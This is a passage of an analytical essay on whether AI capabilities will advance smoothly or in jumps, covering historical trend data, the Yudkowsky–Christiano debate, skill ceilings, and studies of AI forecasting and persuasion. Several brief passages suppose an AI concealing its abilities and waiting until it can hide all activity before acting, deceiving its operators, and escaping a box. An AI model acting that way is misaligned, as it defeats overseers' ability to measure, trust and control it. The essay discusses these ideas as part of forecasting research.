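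How far ahead of trend the *Great Eastern* was depends on the curve a researcher fits to earlier ships. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It was also a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

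That failure fits Christiano's argument, which is about things people compete to improve. Few shipowners were trying to build the largest possible ship, so nobody had built the intermediate sizes first. Grace found a similar pattern across the whole sample. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, though three is too few to show much. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, had a jump of ten years.

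Forecasters could have predicted some jumps by tracking a different measure. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but for years none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record speed jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner. A forecaster could have predicted this from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the record of Atlantic crossings alone.

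Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump and its rough size. For AI, this suggests tracking the skills that a dangerous task requires as well as success at the task. A system might improve steadily at every stage of breaking into a computer network but fail every complete attempt until it could do the last stage.

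A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees an AI ability jump should not assume that progress will return to its old speed.

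Sometimes AI progress is smooth on the chosen measure but has abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 might lead to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 a few years later transforms society. Someone who knew where human ability lay on the scale could use the constant growth rate to predict the important year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a related point about the world economy, whose growth over 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve even though the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia.

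Forecasters usually have no such scale for AI. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the writer Gwern observed that no one could have known in advance, from a model's score for predicting text, that the model would be useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that people could read the important thresholds off the smooth curve if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about benchmarks, the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures should propose better ones.

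Both of them have a point. Christiano's measures are useful because they are public and his predictions about them could turn out to be wrong. But a developer could not tell from a smooth rise in revenue whether the next model can design a virus. The developer would need to measure that ability itself, or the skills that make it up.

### Reasons why general AI might be an exception

Even if jumps are rare in general, AI might be unusually prone to them. AI Impacts considered eleven reasons for thinking so in an earlier review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general capability at about the human level). It found none of them convincing but treated the question as open.

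Several of the reasons concern the technology. Intelligence might depend on one simple idea, so that whoever found it would leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. AI might also improve itself in an accelerating loop. AI Impacts replies that such loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and long enough to dominate everything else. This seems weaker than the first reply, because most of those loops don't speed up the research that drives them. The reviewers said that good quantitative models of the loop could change their minds.

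Another reason is that software is easy to copy, so the first human-level system could quickly become millions. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they argue that even a moderately gifted AI would outcompete humanity. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that already has many copies. Copying would cause an upheaval only if the new system were far better than its predecessor, and that jump would have happened before the copying. This reply is strong if Christiano is right about predecessors, but it assumes his claim and so isn't evidence for it.

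Small improvements may also bring large rewards at certain thresholds. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. If one succeeded, buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They were vastly more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were cheaper for the same effect.

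This reply keeps the trend in value smooth but allows performance to jump, as the speed of the bullets does in the example. Someone forecasting what an AI system will be able to do needs to predict its performance, which corresponds to the speed of the bullet and not the cost of the gun.

Human level might be such a threshold, because a small improvement from slightly worse than people to slightly better would let a system replace them. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and that a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so machines would overtake people at many different times. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect.

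Uneven AI skill could also cause sudden change. A car that can safely drive itself everywhere might be superb at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer when such cars go on sale. AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt new technology piece by piece. For example, drivers already let computers plan their routes. But the reviewers concede that some advantages don't transfer this way, since a computer can't give a human driver faster reactions.

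The review relies on about five verified jumps, because AI Impacts wrote it before finishing the larger investigation. Its description of the base rate as "extremely low" looks too strong given Grace's later results. Its replies to the individual arguments don't depend much on the base rate, except where they appeal to the rarity of jumps.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to gradual progress is the human species. Humans and chimpanzees diverged from a common ape-like ancestor recently in evolutionary terms. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. Both steps increased intelligence, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft.

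An observer who plotted the tool use of apes over millions of years would have found nothing in the data to suggest a nuclear power station. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He takes this to refute the idea that a system with nearly all the ingredients must have a large part of the impact. In his view, natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting ability happened to be general enough for nuclear physics. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of new abilities. An AI developer might come across a similar change.

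He adds examples from business and engineering. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% more slowly. He chose these memorable cases because they fit his argument. Astral Codex Ten complains that both sides can produce such analogies indefinitely. The AI Impacts sample, though flawed, is a better guide to how common such cases are.

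Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better inventors could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales rise sharply from almost nothing. Managers who cared about profit would never have missed such an easy gain for so long. AI developers care a great deal about usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find easy gains early, while the gains are still small.

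*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* gives a more specific version. Inventiveness is far more valuable to an animal that can learn what others have already invented. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that built up knowledge in this way, but once our ancestors had one, selection for inventiveness became much stronger. AI systems learn from human writing from the start, so they already have this benefit and cannot suddenly gain it later. AI Impacts also suggests that much of humanity's success may come from groups sharing ideas through language, and that individual humans may be less exceptional than they seem.

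Yudkowsky replied that these answers explain why the human case might be different but don't show that AI progress will be smooth. In another of the 2021 transcripts, he argued to Ngo that if culture was a threshold for humans, the natural guess is that the history of AI will have some odd thresholds of its own. He thought people imagine smooth progress in AI only because they don't yet know the details. He also suggested that AI could advance faster because a developer may be able to simply run more of an AI system, while human brains cannot be enlarged or joined together.

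Ngo responded that people will do whatever AI systems can't. If an AI can do nine parts of a job, a person will do the tenth, so the AI will be useful before it can do all ten. He thought that culture had been such a sharp threshold for humans because no other species was there to help, and that our ancestors would have developed more gradually if they could have learned a culture from another intelligent species.

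Christiano's answer depends on how similar AI training is to product design. Companies want useful systems, but many of a model's abilities come from pretraining, which rewards it only for predicting text. This is like evolution producing mathematicians by selecting for something else. But a company can test each model and then train it directly on whatever proves valuable, whereas nothing in evolution tested whether chimpanzees were close to being good at physics. Developers are likely to find an unexpected ability quickly, but perhaps only after the model has it.

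The human leap also took time. About seven million years of intermediate species separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and Astral Codex Ten says that *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics. It also offers a conversion that it admits is very forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year. At the 2026 pace of several model releases a year, even a leap like ours might pass through a few systems that people could examine. But they would have to recognise that a leap was under way, and they might have only a few months to prepare.

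### Thresholds in self-improvement

Yudkowsky thinks that a small difference matters most when AI systems start to improve themselves. Christiano had written that AI systems will be mediocre at improving themselves before any become great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes, on average, k more atoms to split. After n rounds, the reaction is k^n times its original size.

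After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a k of 0.999 shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while one with a k of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky concluded that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction dies out when too many neutrons escape or go to waste, but an AI system keeps the improvements it has already made. Any system that can keep improving itself, however slowly, is in that sense already above the threshold. Today's AI researchers and their tools also form a self-improving system, which AI coding assistants had begun to speed up slightly by 2021. Yudkowsky's sudden explosion requires a long period in which better AI barely helps research, followed by a point where it helps enormously. Astral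 Codex Ten saw no particular evidence for this pattern.

Improvements can run out, though, much as neutrons can escape. Progress would fade if each advance made the next one harder to find by more than it helped the search, and would accelerate if it helped by more. So there may well be a threshold, but developers could see it coming. A physicist who measures k as it rises from 0.9 to 0.99 can tell that 1 is close. Likewise, a developer that measures how much its AI systems speed up its own research has some warning, if the measurements are good and k doesn't rise too fast.

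### Which side made predictions in advance?

Any theory can look good if its supporters choose examples after the event, so in 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind". He said that, on his model, he was not supposed to know this, apart from rare flashes of predictability.

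In a separate exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about expected utility theory, which underlies Yudkowsky's wider views. In this theory, an ideal agent gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky believes any AI good enough at solving unfamiliar problems will come to behave roughly like this. Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made using the theory. He argued that a theory used to make such strong claims about things nobody can yet check should also help people understand some things they can check.

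Yudkowsky replied that most of the theory's predictions, such as that people will want some things more than others, sound too obvious to impress anyone. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which correctly implies that people will enjoy sex but gets no credit because everybody already knew that. He said he would love to have detailed advance predictions, but without them he had to use the evidence available, like someone lost in a forest trying to work out which way is north. Ngo accepted that fitting past data counts for something, but he thought Yudkowsky was ignoring that clever people have often badly overestimated how well their theories fit the data they already had.

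The earlier question, unlike the exchange about utility, directly tests whether AI will advance in jumps, and Yudkowsky answered it candidly. If his model gives no basis for predicting which abilities will come before AGI, then a forecaster also can't learn much from it about a slightly superhuman system, except that the system may be surprising.

He also admitted that in 2008 he had wrongly concentrated on AI systems redesigning themselves as the route to rapid progress. Developers instead got powerful abilities much more simply, by training with far more computing power. He thinks Hanson did worse, because Hanson's arguments implied that AI would not advance so quickly or so generally, and he says that progress between 2015 and 2020 was even faster and more general than he himself had expected. Christiano disagreed. He thought that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they implied anything about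 those years, had been much more wrong than right.

Ngo argued that AI would become better at scientific research than people of low ability before it reached AGI. Yudkowsky guessed instead that systems trained as they were then, without much general intelligence, would stall below even the least able people. Those people have general intelligence too, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of narrower AI fell exactly between them and Einstein. Ngo also predicted that mathematics would be like Go, a board game that AI had mastered without deep general thought, and Yudkowsky shared the sense that mathematics was easier for AI than science.

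AI has since settled mathematical questions that specialists could not. This fits Ngo's prediction well but is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's guess, although he could answer that mathematics is not experimental science, or that the newest systems do have a good deal of general intelligence. But if they do, they acquired it over a series of models that people could test and compare, which is roughly how Christiano said it would happen.

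### What each view rules out

The two sides could settle more of their disagreement if they gave different odds for the same events. Suppose a gradualist thinks each of ten AI trends has a 95% chance of continuing smoothly for another year, and a rival gives each 80%. If the trends are independent and all ten continue, the evidence favours the gradualist by (0.95/0.80)^10, or about 5.6 to 1. A break in a single trend would favour the rival by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1.

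Yudkowsky doesn't accept the role of that rival, because he expects the economy, for example, to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. As Astral Codex Ten remarks, until the last moment such a world looks the same as one that keeps growing steadily. Years of smooth progress therefore count only slightly against him. He also can't claim much credit for past surprises unless his theory had made them more likely than Christiano's did. After hours of discussion, the two agreed on only one bet, about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

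Christiano's view rules out more. A large jump in an ability that many well-funded groups were already trying to improve would count heavily against it. He allows for jumps where few people have been trying, and he partly explains the sudden success of the Go program AlphaGo this way, though people dispute whether it was a jump at all. If he could apply this exception to every ability, he could explain away any jump. But he also predicted that investment in AI would grow enormously and that such surprises would then become rarer. Now that investment has grown, he can use the exception only for abilities that developers have neglected.

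Companies compete to make models better at programming, so Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect each model to program somewhat better than the last. But the most worrying abilities may be ones that few companies compete to improve, such as deceiving a model's operators or designing weapons. If these skills emerge as by-products of general improvement, the argument for smooth progress applies to them much less directly.

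A forecaster also needs an accurate view of the latest system. Yudkowsky expects the most advanced prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale, in which case the public may see a jump where the laboratory saw steady improvement. He also warns that a system might conceal what it can do. He argues that an AI that could hide 95% of its activity would have reason to wait until it could hide all of it, and then act. Even if its abilities had grown smoothly, forecasters would have been extrapolating from test scores that reflected only the abilities it chose to reveal.

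## The view that small advantages buy little in many fields

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how fast AI systems will improve. Other researchers think forecasters should look instead at the fields in which those systems will work. A field's skill ceiling is the level beyond which more ability brings no better results. If the best humans are already close to the ceiling, an AI system can achieve only slightly more than they do, however clever it is. A forecaster could then set an upper limit on the system's achievements by studying the field, before anyone has built the system.

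As Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), humans can be close to the best possible performance on a task for two reasons. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nothing could do it well. For example, weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the best simulations do worse than a guess based on local historical records. Chess belongs to neither group, since machines have kept improving long after overtaking the best humans.

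### Predicting a pinball

The limit is easy to calculate for one hard task, which *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes. A player tries to keep a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table for as long as possible. Each disk has radius R, and the gaps between them are at least L wide.

Suppose you know the ball's path only to within some tiny distance d. You can picture this as two balls on parallel paths, a distance d apart:

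1. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces in slightly different directions at those points, at least d/R apart (in radians).
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference to at least 2d/R.
3. The two paths spread apart as the balls cross the gap. When they reach the next disk, they are at least L × 2d/R apart.

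Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes this factor 5, so:

error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error

An atom is about 10^(−10) metres across. An error of that size in the ball's starting position grows to only about 0.04 mm after eight bounces, but after 12 it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the rules are simple and you already know them. Better equipment can't help beyond this point either, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain.

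By the same formula, a player who measures the starting position twice as precisely as a rival can predict the ball's path for less than half a bounce longer. Improving the precision a million times, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds only about nine bounces. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and in all of them even much better measurement extends predictions only a little.

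Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the disks as much as they can. A forecaster who estimated a professional's score from the 12-bounce limit would be badly wrong, because the professional's plan doesn't depend on predicting those bounces.

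The main reply to arguments from chaos is that a capable agent can choose plans that don't require predicting the chaotic quantity. It can also keep correcting its course, as a driver does in a gusty wind, or predict averages when it can't predict single events. People have built cities and cured diseases despite the limits chaos puts on them. How much a slightly superhuman system can achieve depends on how many good plans people have missed, which the pinball calculation doesn't measure.

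Chaos rules out some plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories full of deadly microscopic machines. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable. People worried about AI can disregard this scenario and concentrate on plans that have fewer steps or that the AI can correct along the way.

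### Long-term strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar idea to running companies and countries. In AI Impacts' summary, they argue that ability helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods the details become unpredictable, so even the best strategist has to rely on rules of thumb. An AI running a company might then do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers for short-term tasks.

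Barak and Edelman support this view with Swedish data, in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons.

AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right but proves less than its proponents claim. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, so an optimal strategist may still need a lot of skill. Chaos instead reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. The Swedish data also have another possible explanation. If companies choose their leaders partly for charm, and charm and intelligence don't always go together, chief executives will be less intelligent on average than doctors even if more intelligence would help them do the job. The data also come entirely from humans, so they can't show what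 happens above the human range. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between humans and a much smarter strategist may be smaller than people expect, but probably isn't close to zero.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the idea of a ceiling into a testable prediction. They think machines far surpassed people at chess mainly because chess rewards fast calculation, and that few real mental tasks are like this. In many others, they expect high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes no one could avoid because the events are partly random. They believe trained people are already near the limit in such fields.

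They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs sharpening. They aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience or a forecaster's slight overconfidence. The word "meaningfully" is also vague, and a generous reader could use it to excuse almost any AI lead. But the two fields they picked, forecasting and persuasion, matter a lot to people worried about AI, and researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on both. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the two claims among predictions that events have falsified or soon will.

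### Forecasting world events

The usual measure of a forecast is its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The human benchmark for AI forecasting is superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study, they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

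The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Every question is about an event that hasn't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Computers generate the "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The "market questions" come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events.

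In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. Its post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, built by the company Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a high p-value doesn't establish it, because a small or noisy sample can also produce one. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

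The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty to make the two sets comparable, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected strongly. In *Not So Fast*, it says that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also considers many of the market questions too easy to answer from databases, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it quotes a forecaster who warned that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four DeepMind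 models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table. By April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

One objection to the human benchmark in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* is weaker than it sounds. A reader thought it unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually better than a typical member's own forecast.

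Good Judgment's most serious objection is about copying market prices. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices available to it, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had done better than repeating the price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 had done worse, and none had reliably done better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. On market questions, then, parity between them might mean only that both were about as good as the market.

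### More recent human forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but had apparently published no results by early December. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more recent comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals for each round, where zero means the teams did equally well.

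| Round | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last round was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This is better evidence than the July announcement because the humans and AI systems worked on the same questions at the same time. It also weakens the argument in *Not So Fast*, which cited the professionals' large lead in earlier Metaculus rounds. Individual humans still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

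In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

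None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, because a draw is consistent with that prediction. If people are near the ceiling, AI systems should stop improving once they catch up, and otherwise they should keep improving. The evidence that matters will therefore come from the rounds after AI systems reach parity. The small change between spring and summer 2026 could equally be the start of a plateau or noise.

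The questions also leave out much of what decision-makers want to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions like this than at ordinary ones. In 2026, experts there still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters, but had no up-to-date measurement.

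### How much room there is above the best forecasters

There are good reasons to expect a limit on how accurate forecasts can be. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, points out that politics is harder to predict than weather because governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. Forecasters also lack crucial data. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and its analysts wrongly decided that the island had no offensive missiles. A cleverer analyst might have been less confident, but still wouldn't have had the photographs. However, these arguments apply to humans as well as machines, and they don't show how close to the limit humans already are.

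Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks they are very close to the limit of possible accuracy. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain. On Metaculus, which mostly covers world events, professionals beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with only 0.04 for the markets in the football study.

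Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best humans, and makes three rough guesses at how far. For one guess, he assumes that people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess grandmasters are from perfect chess. By these guesses, on questions that a prediction market puts at 50%, the best possible AI would give the true outcome an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%.

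These gains are larger than they look. A well-calibrated forecaster who answered either 64% or 36% on every such question would assign the true outcome an average probability of only 54% (0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54). Yet someone with that skill could repeatedly pay 50 cents for bets worth 64 cents. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. That is encouraging for the company, but the record is too short to show a lasting advantage.

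### Persuasion

AI Impacts suggested that chaos might also protect people from manipulation. Small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them grow in less than a second. An AI therefore probably couldn't copy a person's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked. But a persuader may not need to predict every detail of the brain's activity.

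Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most thorough comparison so far. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

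| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the debaters still lost to it by 4.1 points. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

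The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, and it then did almost exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the shift, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

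Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation does worse here than their prediction. They thought speed matters in only a few fields, but it turned out to matter in persuasion by text. Yet the tie at human speed suggests that the AI had no great insight into people that the debaters lacked, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, to keep the human side from using AI-written text. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed humans to work in teams and use simple tools, and a team that could paste in prepared paragraphs might have narrowed the gap.

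In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by about 21p. Participants gave up real money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving a pound to charity is also a much less serious step than handing over savings or helping an AI escape.

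The effects also faded. A follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, found that the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Shopping may be no better a test of self-interest, because a chatbot can change what people buy without their regarding themselves as worse off. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 26.8% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed those products first. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. But when the researchers offered cash instead, these people valued their choices at least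 as highly as those who had chosen freely.

People may be harder to persuade when larger sums are involved, but the only recent experiment with a larger sum didn't really test this, because the researchers told the AI to advise, not to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, but average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion. The amounts the AI suggested averaged about the same as those the human advisers suggested. The result does show that people can rate an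 adviser as very convincing without changing what they do.

AI is already superhuman at changing people's opinions, at least temporarily, in short text conversations. Nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of AI and skilled humans at getting people to do something seriously harmful to themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one ethically.

### Steep returns just above the best humans

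The opposite view is that a small advantage matters most at the very top. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues for it from the example of Albert Einstein:

1. Einstein was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections.
2. He achieved vastly more than they did. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, he proposed that light comes in packets, explained the jiggling of tiny particles in water, and published special relativity.
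3. So near the top of the human range, a small gain in intelligence can bring a huge gain in results.
4. Einstein's brain needed no more training than theirs, so a small change in an AI system's design might produce a similar leap.

Simple mathematics makes the third step plausible. Suppose the S-shaped formula that relates ability to the chance of solving a problem has a slope of 1, and a system's ability rises by one point. On problems four points below its old level, its success rate goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, which hardly anyone would notice. On problems four points above, it goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, so the system solves more than twice as many. The same improvement can therefore be worth almost nothing in routine work and a great deal in research, where the remaining problems are the ones everybody else has failed to solve.

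One commenter objected that Einstein's example shows only the value of a relative advantage. He was slightly ahead of everyone else, so he reached the undiscovered physics first, and his success is weak evidence of how much intelligence can do in absolute terms. This criticism of the essay is fair but not very reassuring, because a system slightly better than the best human in every science would have the same relative advantage in all of them at once.

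The first step is much weaker. Nobody measured how far Einstein was ahead of his colleagues. The essay places him about one standard deviation above a great physics professor, but psychologists scale intelligence scores to fit a bell curve, so a small gap in standard deviations needn't be a small gap in ability. He is also the most striking case among many thousands of scientists, and he worked when physics was ready for new ideas. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, and Marian Smoluchowski independently explained the jiggling of tiny particles in liquid in 1906. Einstein's idea that light comes in packets is a better example for the essay, since most physicists rejected it for well over a decade.

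Another commenter doubted that the argument about brains applies to AI, for much the same reason that Christiano gave about chimpanzees. Evolution didn't select for skill at abstract physics, but developers already train AI systems hard on mathematics and science, and have probably found most of the easy adjustments. They may still find a new training method, though.

Someone who replied to that comment noted that neither Einstein nor the mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been superhumanly good at making money or changing politics. They may not have wanted to be, but we would also expect this if a small lead in ability helps far more in theoretical physics than in fields that depend so much on chance and other people's reactions.

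## How machines crossed the human range in games, images and mathematics

Knowing that a system is slightly better than the best human is more useful if it stays that way for a while. If machines take decades to progress from a beginner's level to a champion's, people can expect to have several years to study systems only a little better than the champion, but if machines take only months, that stage may end before anyone has learned much from it. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists fields in which its researchers have timed this progress. The table gives four of them, plus a separate study of image recognition.

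| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rated above any human, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
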